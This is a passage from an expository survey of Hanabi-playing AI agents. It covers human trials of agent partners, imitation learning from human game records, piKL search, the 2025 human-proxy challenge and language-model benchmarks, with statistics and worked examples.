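Knowing the partner's true style raised the score by about 0.7 points, but trying to estimate it lowered the score by 1.7. In one set of games that Canaan and colleagues checked, the agent underestimated information per play by 0.20 on average, or four steps on the scale. This is probably because a partner's style depends on its teammate. For example, if Ben plays any card that seems likely enough to fit, he will know more about the cards he plays when Ana gives detailed hints than when she gives vague ones. The researchers had measured each partner's style in games with a copy of itself, so the same partner could look quite different in a mixed team.

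The organisers introduced a Learning track for 2019, in which each partner keeps the same label across games so that an agent can collect statistics about it. Two labels can belong to the same policy. The organisers also raised the time limit to one second per move. According to *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Goodman's agent won again in 2019.

Competitions with hidden partners have since moved beyond rule-based agents. Softmax hosts an online contest for teams of four players controlled by language models. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* of 2025 ranks agents on a public leaderboard by their scores with human proxies. Because those proxies imitate H-Group players, an agent that interprets hints only literally will miss part of their meaning.

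## What happens when people play with AI partners?

People's opinions of an AI partner depend only weakly on the score they reach with it. An agent's results with other programs can also poorly predict its results with people. The studies below all use two-player games in which the person and the agent communicate only through their moves. Judging by their descriptions, the studies all use partial scoring.

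### Hints chosen for how people read them

In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017) built an agent on the idea that people expect a reason behind every hint. They drew on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who observed that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and unambiguous. Outer, the older bot they started from, sometimes gives hints only to add to its partner's knowledge. If Ben holds four red cards and can't play any of them, he learns a lot from a red hint, but he will probably conclude that one of them is playable.

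The new agent first decides what Ben should do with each card: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if he has to. It then predicts how he would respond to every possible hint. It assumes he acts only on the cards the hint points at, playing each one if it could be playable and otherwise discarding it if that could be harmless. The agent rejects any hint that would make him play or discard the wrong card. It gives each remaining hint 3 points for each card he would play, 2 for each useless card he would discard, and 1 for each discard that still has a spare copy.

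In a made-up example, the red stack is at 2, the other stacks are each at 1, and nobody has discarded anything. Ben has received no hints and holds a red 3, a green 4, a blue 3, a white 5 and a yellow 1.

| Possible hint | Cards it points at | Predicted response | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | red 3 | plays it | 3 |
| 1s | yellow 1 | discards it | 2 |
| 4s | green 4 | discards it | 1 |
| 5s | white 5 | keeps it | 0 |
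| 3s | red 3, blue 3 | may play either | rejected |
| Yellow | yellow 1 | plays it | rejected |

The agent hints red. It would never give the hint about 5s, because protecting a card earns no points, even though protecting cards is one of the two main uses of hints in the H-Group system.

Eger and colleagues tested two versions. The hint-only version chooses its own hints this way but plays a card only when the card is certain to fit. The full version also treats its partner's hints as requests. In 10,000 games with copies of themselves, the full version averaged 17.1 points, the hint-only version 12.6 and Outer 12.8.

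The agents ranked differently when they played with people. The researchers recruited 224 participants through social media and board game forums, most of whom played board or card games very often. Each played a first game with one of the three agents, chosen at random, on one of five shuffles of the deck. In these games, the hint-only version scored significantly higher than both Outer (p < 0.0001) and the full version (p = 0.03). The full version produced some of the best results but also many poor ones, probably because the team can lose a life when the agent acts on a hint that the person meant differently.

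Participants could then continue with randomly chosen agents, and they played 1,211 games in all. Across all games, the full version clearly beat Outer and no longer differed significantly from the hint-only version. Eger and colleagues suggest that people had learned to expect purposeful play. The 987 additional games came only from people who wanted to continue, so they may not represent the whole group. Hu and colleagues put the average score with people at around 15 points.

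People who saw more intention behind an agent's moves also liked it more (rank correlation of 0.45) and rated its skill higher (0.52). Among participants who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of 14 rated the full version at least 3 out of 5 for enjoyment, compared with 7 of 33 for the hint-only version. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it is an early sign that people can enjoy one agent more than another even when their scores are similar.

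### Other-play at a board game club

In 2020, Hu and colleagues compared how well people played with an other-play agent and with a SAD agent trained without other-play. Both agents were trained with SAD's auxiliary task. The 20 participants were members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with each agent, in random order, and received no information about either. Two different people played each shuffle of the deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent.

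| Agent (2020) | Average with people | Standard error | Games lost on lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with other-play | 15.75 | 1.23 | 45% |
| SAD without other-play | 9.15 | 1.18 | 85% |

Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 shuffles, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004), so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 points. Under strict scoring, the agent without other-play could have averaged at most 3.75, even with a perfect score in every game it survived.

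The weaker agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents trained from other random seeds, but it scored less than half that with people. A high cross-play score therefore does not guarantee good play with people.

### Similar scores, different opinions

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) recorded the score and also asked people what they thought of their partners. They report that an earlier survey by Liang and colleagues (2019) had only one significant result, which was that players were more likely to think that study's agent was human.

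Researchers compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written bot, and expected people to prefer other-play because it is trained to play with unfamiliar partners. After a practice game, 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. About half started with each agent. Participants rated their own experience from 1 to 7, and 19 chose 6 or 7.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but a moderate difference between the agents could go unnoticed in 174 games with random shuffles. Some people did much better with one agent than with the other. Of the five whose totals differed most, four scored higher with other-play.

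Opinions were far less balanced. Participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable and considered it the better player. They also felt they understood it better and that it understood them better. The only question without a clear preference was about mental effort. Experienced players rated other-play much lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

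Three people scored 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, but all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points in three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained of the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people reported little mental effort because they had given up trying to work with it.

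Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this impossible. They tested only one learned agent, so they could not say whether people dislike learned agents in general.

### Eight agents and 241 people

The same research group returned to this question with more people and agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). They analysed ratings from 241 participants recruited through a university's research pool and mailing lists. Many had never played Hanabi, while 93 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or higher. Everyone watched an introduction and had to pass a test on the rules.

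Each participant played four games with one agent and then four with another, without knowing what either agent was. The first game of each set was practice. Participants earned $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score. After each set, they rated how far they agreed with statements about teamwork, trust, predictability, mutual understanding and the team's prospects. Siu and colleagues added up six of these answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

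The eight agents included one trained with other-play and three trained with different levels of off-belief learning. Another was trained with Any-Play, which rewards diverse play. HolmesBot and SmartBot follow hand-written rules, and RandomBot picks legal moves at random.

Before the trial, Siu and colleagues measured how the agents played with other programs. The table shows average scores in two-player games and the share of each agent's turns that went to each of three kinds of move.

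| Agent | Self-play | With agents from other methods | Discards a card it knows is playable | Plays a card it knows is unplayable | Plays a card it knows is playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
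| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

The off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings from people. Learned agents can therefore be more popular than hand-written ones, and the 2021 result applied to one particular agent. Other-play and Any-Play did best with unfamiliar programs, but with people, both received lower ratings and scored fewer points than the off-belief agents did. The choice of test programs may explain part of this reversal, because several were trained with SAD or variants of it. These may have suited other-play, which builds on SAD, better than people did.

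RandomBot came last, as expected. SmartBot and other-play received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues describe these results as largely in line with their 2021 study, but that study found a clear preference for SmartBot. The difference may come from the participants, because the later group contained a much larger share of novices. In the 2021 study, novices rated the two agents about equally, and most of the gap came from experienced players.

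### Which properties predicted the ratings?

Siu and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each property of an agent and its teamwork ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the ratings follow the property exactly along a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. RandomBot differs so much from the other agents that it can create or hide a correlation by itself, so they report results with and without it.

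| Property | Correlation without RandomBot | Correlation with RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Cross-play score, same method (learned agents only) | 0.23 | – |
| Score with agents from other methods | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Variety of moves | 0.30 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Variety of pairs of move and reply | 0.23 | 0.47 |
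| How much a move reveals about the next reply (curved fit) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Plays a card it knows is unplayable | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Plays a card it knows is playable | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Without RandomBot, the score that the agent and person achieved together accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). People whose team scored five more points rated the agent, on average, one point higher out of 35. Even the best predictor in the table accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation.

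The variety of moves is the entropy of an agent's choices:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where p(x) is the share of its turns on which the agent makes move x. An agent that always discards its oldest card has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 20 possible moves equally often has an entropy of about 3. HolmesBot reaches 2.56 and off-belief level 2 reaches 2.82. Siu and colleagues suggest that people like partners with a more varied and exploratory style, but they don't expect this to hold for every task. In a factory, people might want a partner that repeats itself.

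The strongest predictor of ratings measures how well one can guess a player's reply from the partner's last move. Ratings were highest at middling values. RandomBot's moves and replies had almost no connection (0.02), HolmesBot and Any-Play had the closest (about 0.45), and the off-belief agents were in between (0.16 to 0.33). A very close connection might make it harder to plan over several turns, or might rest on signals that people don't understand.

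These comparisons are weaker than the number of participants suggests. Each property measured in games between programs has one value per agent, so without RandomBot its correlation rests on seven points, which a curve can fit fairly easily. Many of the properties also rise and fall together, so Siu and colleagues tested them one at a time, and the results can't show which of them people respond to.

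They say in their summary that the score predicts preference less well than "strategic dominance" (how often an agent makes obviously good or bad moves), but this result depends on including RandomBot. Without it, the score predicts preference as well as the best of these measures. Cross-play with the same method looks slightly better than the score (0.23 against 0.20), but it covers only the five learned agents.

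Siu and colleagues calculate that an agent's rating falls by 9 points if the share of turns on which it discards a card it knows is playable rises by one percentage point. But none of the seven agents did this on more than 0.5 per cent of its turns, so the estimate extends beyond the range they observed.

Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such moves. In 43 per cent of the presses that followed a played card, the agent already had information showing that the card was unplayable. In 13 per cent of those that followed a discard, it had information showing that the discarded card was playable. Both moves are rare in games between programs, so people evidently notice them.

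### How a human partner compares

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate human and AI partners under the same conditions, which none of the studies above did. They were testing two new questionnaires. One measures how cooperative a partner seems, for example whether it makes its goals clear. The other measures whether the two players felt like a team, including how much each contributed.

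In one Hanabi study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned the game by playing with a rule-based agent. The order varied. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Partner | Seems cooperative | Sense of being a team | Partner's contribution | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
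| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Piers | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Rainbow | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Participants rated Piers only slightly less cooperative than a human partner (p = 0.02), and the two did not differ significantly on the second questionnaire as a whole. Rainbow scored far lower than either. Participants rated their own contribution about equally highly with every partner. Attig and colleagues suspect that these self-ratings partly reflect people's flattering view of themselves, and that the game leaves little room to cooperate less.

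After playing, but before filling in the questionnaires, participants learned whether their partner had been a person or a program. This couldn't have affected their play, but it may have affected their ratings. The result is also weak evidence about learning agents in general, because Attig and colleagues expected Rainbow to do badly after training with a single partner. They chose it to check that good and bad partners would get different ratings on the questionnaires. They report no game scores for these teams, so their study can't show whether partners were rated higher when their teams scored more points.

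### Why score and preference can separate

Suppose a human player, Ana, gives an agent two hints that identify its green 2, which is playable. The agent discards the card. This regains a hint token, and the team can still score 25 if the other green 2 turns up later. But Ana now doubts whether the agent will act on her next hint. Her answers to questions about trust and understanding will probably reflect the mistake, even if the final score doesn't.

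The score also depends on the person's own efforts. Someone who learns that a partner ignores certain hints can work around this habit and still do well. In the 2021 study, scores rose in the second set of games, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adapting. A team can therefore score well even when the person finds the partnership tiring or no longer enjoys it.

Luck further weakens the connection between scores and ratings. Each person in the 2025 study played only three scored games with an agent, on shuffles of varying difficulty. Some will have scored low with a good partner or high with a poor one, and may have allowed for this in their ratings.

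People's opinions of an AI partner also depend on how well they know its conventions. Siu and colleagues consider only the current turn, so they count discarding a known playable card as a mistake because playing it would score a point at once. Under FireFlower's conventions, the same discard can signal that the partner holds another copy of the card. People who don't know this convention see the discard as a blunder.

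The 2025 study suggests two remedies. Developers can train agents to avoid moves that look senseless to people, even when those moves would help later, or they can explain the moves to people in advance. Avoiding such moves could lower the score, and explaining them takes time that players meeting for the first time don't have.

### Short acquaintances with silent partners

The trials mostly measure first impressions, since participants played between one and four games with each agent, apart from those who chose to continue in the 2017 study. The improvement over time suggests that longer partnerships could produce different results, and an agent with an unusual but consistent style might gain the most from them.

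The 2021 study also suggests that experts judge some agents more harshly than novices do, but only ten of its 29 participants counted as novices. The 2025 study recorded familiarity with the game but did not report ratings by experience, so its correlations may reflect what beginners want but not what an H-Group player would notice.

The agents could not discuss conventions before a game or explain a move afterwards, although Siu and colleagues point out that human players commonly do both. A fairer test of a long-term partner would let the person read a summary of the agent's conventions or ask why it discarded a particular card. Such a test could also show whether people object to a strange convention itself or only to not knowing it.

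The results do not cover larger teams either, where a person could compare several partners in the same game and one bad hint could confuse several players. The 2025 study also had to leave out the piKL agents, which use records of human games and had some of the best reported results with people, because their developers had not released them.

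## Can agents learn human-compatible play from records of human games?

Online game sites have stored hundreds of thousands of Hanabi games between people, far more than any trial with human partners could produce. Developers have built agents that play well with people by using enough of these records. Agents trained on only about a thousand human games have so far done worse than the best agent trained without any.

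### Copying recorded moves

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the moves in recorded human games. On each turn, a neural network receives everything the player had seen so far and assigns a probability to every legal move. Training raises the probability of the move the player made. When the trained policy plays, it usually makes the move with the highest probability.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a model to imitate human players using 235,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. It predicted 64 per cent of moves in games it had not seen. The people in the training games averaged 15.88 points, but the model averaged 19.72 under strict scoring when playing with a copy of itself, partly because it always makes the most likely move, which filters out many individual mistakes.

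A clone learns only from positions that people have reached. An odd move may lead to positions that hardly appear in the records, where the clone's predictions can be arbitrarily bad and another mistake is more likely. Even without this effect, a clone that blundered on 1 per cent of its team's turns would blunder at least once in about half of its 65-turn games.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live, in which people averaged about 23 points, and trained agents to imitate human play. When these agents played with copies of themselves, and games in which they lost all their lives scored zero, the two-player agents averaged about 19 points. The three-player agents averaged only 5 to 7 and lost all their lives in 66 to 76 per cent of games.

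The choice of records may have made this worse. The lowest score in the collection is 1, so the collection seems to leave out games that ended with a third lost life, which score zero. A clone trained on these records has few examples of games going badly wrong to learn from.

### Training a partner for the clone

A best response is an agent trained to score as high as possible with a particular partner. If that partner is a clone with a fixed policy, the agent can treat the clone as part of the game, like the deck, so ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train it.

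The best response that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.19 points with their clone, 3.5 more than two clones averaged together. They suspect that some of this gain comes from exploiting the clone's flaws. For example, if people almost never repeat a hint about 5s, the clone's reaction to a repeated hint is arbitrary. If the clone happens to react by playing its newest card, the agent can learn to use the repeated hint as a code for "play your newest card", which would only confuse a human partner.

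In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) used a much simpler clone, built from 376 of his own decisions. His agent, Cyclone, rates each move by a weighted sum of 12 factors, such as whether it plays a playable card.

In the version that imitates Kantack, a successful play is worth 1, a failed play is worth −1 if it doesn't end the game, and discarding a card that isn't the last copy is worth 0.1. If the other factors don't apply, playing a card with a 50 per cent chance of fitting is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is less than 0.1, so Cyclone discards. At 60 per cent, playing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so Cyclone plays the card.

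Kantack adjusted the weights until this version agreed with 64 per cent of his recorded decisions. He then trained another version to play well with it. The new version gave much more weight to getting its partner to play playable cards (10 instead of 1.5) and discarded more readily. Kantack suggests that discarding more readily spares the human partner from a task the agent does better.

The second version won a 2021 challenge at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It averaged 16.5 points in two-player games with a pool of 21 people it had not trained with, about four points more than an off-belief agent. Each average covers at least 49 games. Kantack presents 16.5 as a record, above the 15.75 that other-play had reached with members of a board game club. But the two scores may not be comparable, because the club's games used partial scoring, Kantack doesn't state how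 the challenge scored lost games, and the two groups of people may have differed in skill.

Cyclone shows that a small amount of human data can be useful if a programmer has already chosen which features of the game the agent considers. Cyclone also has only 12 weights, so it has far less capacity than a large neural network to develop conventions that work only with copies of itself.

### Search that stays close to human play

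*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced piKL, a search method that improves on a clone without straying too far from it. It gives each move a probability according to the rule

P(a) ∝ h(a) × e^(Q(a) / λ),

where h(a) is the probability that the human model gives to move a, Q(a) is the final score that search estimates for it, and λ controls how closely the agent follows the human model. A large λ keeps it close to human play, and a small one gives more weight to the estimated score.

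In an invented position, Ana has three moves to choose from:

| Ana's move | Human model | Estimated score | piKL, λ = 5 | piKL, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard her oldest card | 60% | 20 | 54% | 31% |
| Hint red to Ben | 35% | 21 | 39% | 50% |
| Play her newest card | 5% | 22 | 7% | 19% |

Only differences in score matter, so we can count just the points above 20. With λ = 1, the discard has a weight of 0.60, the hint 0.35 × e¹ = 0.95 and the play 0.05 × e² = 0.37. The weights add up to 1.92, so the hint gets 0.95 / 1.92 = 50 per cent.

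In cooperative games, always making the most probable move works better than picking a move at random according to these probabilities. Ana therefore discards if λ is 5 and gives the hint if λ is 1. She plays her newest card, the move with the highest estimated score, only if λ is below about 0.5.

Hu and colleagues used this idea in three stages to build an agent called piKL3:

1. They let piKL play 250,000 games with itself, using various values of λ to represent players of different strength, and trained a new human model on these games. It averaged 21.8 to 22.7 in two-player self-play under strict scoring, compared with 19.72 for the original clone. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.
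2. They trained a best response to this model, with a small penalty for moves that people rarely make. A move that people make 1 per cent of the time has to be worth at least 0.39 points more than one they make 50 per cent of the time.
3. During play, the agent searches for improvements on the best response with λ = 2. A move that the best response makes 50 times less often than another must look almost eight points better to replace it. The search is there to prevent disasters in unfamiliar positions, and it rarely changes anything else.

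### How piKL3 did with people

In the first of two experiments, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through social media, advertisements and Hanabi forums. Each tester played three two-player games in random order: one with piKL3, one with the plain best response to the clone and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Players had anonymous usernames and couldn't chat, and the agents varied their thinking time to be harder to recognise.

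The table shows average scores under strict scoring, with standard errors. Testers rated their own skill.

| Testers (2022) | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.0 ± 7.1 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
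| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts, but the evidence for this is weak. Its lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times the standard error if the games are treated as independent. The two agents did about equally well. The newcomers' average with piKL3 comes from one game with 20 points and another with none.

The experts' low average may also reflect unfamiliar conditions. Hu and colleagues note that advanced players usually play with people they know and rarely choose the standard two-player game. When experts played with expert testers, who probably knew the same conventions, they averaged 23.1 points, more than either agent did with those testers.

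In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point.

| Agent (2022) | Games | Average with experts | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best response | 111 | 21.2 ± 0.6 | 22.5% |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.2 ± 0.5 | 31.9% |

piKL3 did better on both measures, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited (p = 0.097 for the average and p = 0.058 for perfect games). Judging by the standard errors, these are one-sided tests, which only ask whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give values about twice as high. The same experts also played many of the games, so the results are not fully independent.

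Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three stages separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. The experiments show that even a plain best response to a clone can play well with people when the clone has been trained on hundreds of thousands of human games.

### Building partners for a public test

Few researchers can pay for trials like these, so the organisers of the 2025 challenge built four human proxies to serve as standard partners, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

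They started with clones trained on Hanab Live games and improved them through self-play. To keep the proxies from drifting away from human play, training minimises

(1 − w) × self-play loss + w × D,

where the self-play loss is the usual PPO training objective, w is a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies, and D measures how far the new policy has moved from the clone:

D = Σ c(a) ln(c(a) / p(a)).

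Here c(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the clone and the new policy give to move a. Suppose the clone hints 80 per cent of the time and discards 20 per cent. If the new policy does each half the time, D is 0.19. If it hints only 1 per cent of the time, D rises to 3.19. The penalty is mild for small changes and severe for a policy that nearly abandons a common human move.

The table shows self-play results under strict scoring.

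| Proxy (2025) | Players | Clone's average | Proxy's average | Games the clone lost on lives | Games the proxy lost on lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| Second | 2 | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| Third | 3 | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 3 | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.0% | 0.2% |

Self-play lets the proxies practise in positions missing from the records, and they almost never lose all their lives.

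### How human are the proxies?

Self-play made the proxies somewhat less accurate at predicting human moves, especially with three players. When the organisers tested them on human games kept out of training, the two-player proxies predicted 63 per cent of moves, compared with 67 per cent for the clones. With three players, the figures were 44 and 51 per cent.

The organisers also trained two-player agents with different values of w. An agent trained without the penalty predicted only 33 per cent of human moves and played badly with the clone. The agent trained with w = 0.2 predicted 64 per cent and played more perfect games in self-play than any other version.

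As a further check, the proxies played with clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies. This shows that the proxies and the clone share conventions, but both come from the same records, so it doesn't independently confirm that people would understand those conventions.

The proxies also match the human games on information per play and communicativeness, the two measures of style from Canaan and colleagues. In the two-player records, the human averages are 0.44 and 0.47, and the proxies are within 0.02 of both. But both measures are averaged over many turns, so two players with incompatible codes could have the same values.

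The organisers checked each move of one game between proxies and found that 58 of the 66 followed H-Group conventions. In one lapse, a player who should have played a blue 3 instead gave two hints and discarded a card on successive turns. They consider most of the mistakes humanlike, but this is their own judgement of a single game.

### Off-belief learning leads the leaderboard

Entrants receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, about 2 per cent of the full collection. This limit is meant to encourage methods that need little human data. The organisers trained their own entries on 1,000 games for each team size and used the rest to compare versions.

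The table shows the initial results with the proxies under strict scoring. In three-player teams, the agent being tested fills one or two of the seats. Each result covers 1,000 games, except that the language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100.

| Agent (2025) | Human information used | 2 players: mean | 2 players: median | 3 players: mean | 3 players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
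| Best response to a clone | 1,000 games | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 1,000 games | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Plain self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | written H-Group rules | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no Hanabi training | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
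| Clone | 1,000 games | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |

Off-belief learning, which builds up the meaning of hints from their literal content, used no human games but did best with two players. The organisers had no trained three-player version to test.

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied group of partners. The organisers used 36 self-play agents, each saved at four points in training, making 144 partners of different strength. This was the method's first test in Hanabi, and the result was disappointing. The partners had learned through self-play, so they may have used many conventions that H-Group players don't know.

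One reference agent, a best response to a clone trained on the full collection, averaged 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three. When the clone had only 1,000 games, the averages were 19.41 and 11.89, so the method works but needs a good clone. The proxies, the other reference, averaged 22.76 and 20.86. The full-data agent had an advantage because its clone learned from the same games as the proxies.

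Human data made a bigger difference with another group of players. Hu and colleagues report that agents trained without human games averaged around 16 with a clone of Board Game Arena players, while piKL3 and the plain best response averaged about 23 with a similar clone. They consider the comparison unfair because piKL3 and the best response had learned from human data. But the gap shows that off-belief learning's success with H-Group proxies may not extend to other groups.

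The ranking also reflects design choices. In the challenge, the other-play and best-response agents used networks without memory, while the off-belief agent came from earlier research. The other-play agent might have done better with memory, which the agents in the 2020 experiments had.

The optional second part of the challenge asks agents to predict moves in unseen human games, which is a different skill from being a good partner. In two-player games, the clone predicted moves best of all the entries and the best response came second to last, although the best response scored nine times as many points as the clone when playing with the proxies.

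### Why the mean and median differ

Under strict scoring, a team that runs out of lives scores zero, so a few such games can lower the mean while barely affecting the median. If a team scores 20 in seven games and zero in the other three, its mean is 14 and its median is 20. Other-play's two-player result is similar, with a mean of 13.91 and a median of 19. It often coordinates with the proxies well enough for a good score, but it runs out of lives in a substantial share of games.

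With the written conventions, DeepSeek-R1 had a median two-player score of 0, so at least half of its games scored nothing. Its mean was 9.91, which means the other games must have averaged at least 19.8. Its low mean is therefore mostly due to losing lives rather than scoring slowly.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest mean with three players, but it led the improved clone by only 0.6 points, too little to be reliable after 100 games. The three-player instructions printed in the paper also mistakenly give the team three information tokens and eight lives, yet end the game when the team has lost all three lives. This may have affected the model's play.

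The blog for the challenge (AH2AC2) lists only these initial results. There are no well-documented newer entries, so it is unclear whether any agent has since outperformed off-belief learning.

### Which people do the records represent?

The games used to train the proxies all follow H-Group conventions. Players combine these conventions in different ways, but a casual player or someone from Board Game Arena may still read the same hint differently. A high score with the proxies therefore shows only that an agent can play with one well-organised community.

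Results with other people agree only partly with the leaderboard. In the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, off-belief agents scored more points with people than other-play agents did, as they do with the proxies. But the off-belief agent in the Johns Hopkins challenge averaged about 12.5 with people, compared with 21.04 on the leaderboard. The training level and scoring rule may have differed. The players did differ, and most of those in the challenge had probably not learned the H-Group system.

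Records from Hanab Live can also include games played by bots. Fukushima and colleagues started with 1,055 completed two-player games from early 2026 and had 598 left after removing those in which a known bot had played a card. A clone trained on unscreened games could therefore be partly imitating other programs, though these figures don't measure how many bots are in the challenge's own collection.

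*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the released games outside the leaderboard, as a second sample to check its measurements of human conventions. Researchers who want a simpler stand-in for a person can use Cautious, a Hanabi partner in *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork. Cautious is based on human play and avoids plays that could lose a life.

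The organisers of the challenge did not test their proxies with live players, a step they call the ultimate validation. They propose comparing how people play with a proxy and with another person, and how people experience each partnership. The leaderboard also can't show how well an agent and a person would learn to play together, because a proxy's policy is fixed. Its memory lets it react to its partner within a game, but it can't change its conventions between games, as a person can after seeing a hint fail.

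## How well do language models play Hanabi?

In a large 2026 test, the best general-purpose language models averaged about 15 to 18 points when playing with copies of themselves under partial scoring. Specialised agents usually score higher, as do people in most of the games they record. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues ran the test, reported in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), because earlier tests had not settled how well language models play.

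*LLMArena* (2024) came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) included them but did not report how many games it used. In its two-player games, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 6 points, whereas Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. DeepSeek-R1 also scored low in two-player games with human proxies, but that test used strict scoring.

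### Three ways to present the game

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Eight were reasoning models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. The other nine were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In each game, every player was a separate copy of the same model. For each prompt, each model played ten fixed shuffles at each team size from two to five, for a total of 40 games. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

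The prompts differed in how much of the work they did for the model:

- The minimal prompt, called Watson, describes the current position and what hints have directly told each player. If Ana hints red to Ben, the prompt lists his red cards as red but doesn't add that his other cards are not red.
- The assisted prompt, Sherlock, lists every colour and rank that each card could still have after the hints so far. It also gives strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities before it moves.
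- The memory prompt, Mycroft, removes those lists. The model has to work out what each player knows, write it down and update its notes on the next turn.

### Scores with copies of themselves

Reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points even with the minimal prompt, while the other models averaged less than 10. With the assisted prompt, Grok-3-mini had the best averages for three players (18.0) and four players (17.4). With two players, o3 averaged half a point more than Grok-3-mini.

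Ramesh and colleagues compare these scores with those of R3D2, the specialised agent that reads positions as text. In self-play, R3D2 averages at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

Partial scoring favours the language models here. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then played cautiously, but sometimes lost the third anyway. Each of those games would score zero under strict scoring. Grok-3-mini avoided losing lives, so its average would probably fall less than Gemini's.

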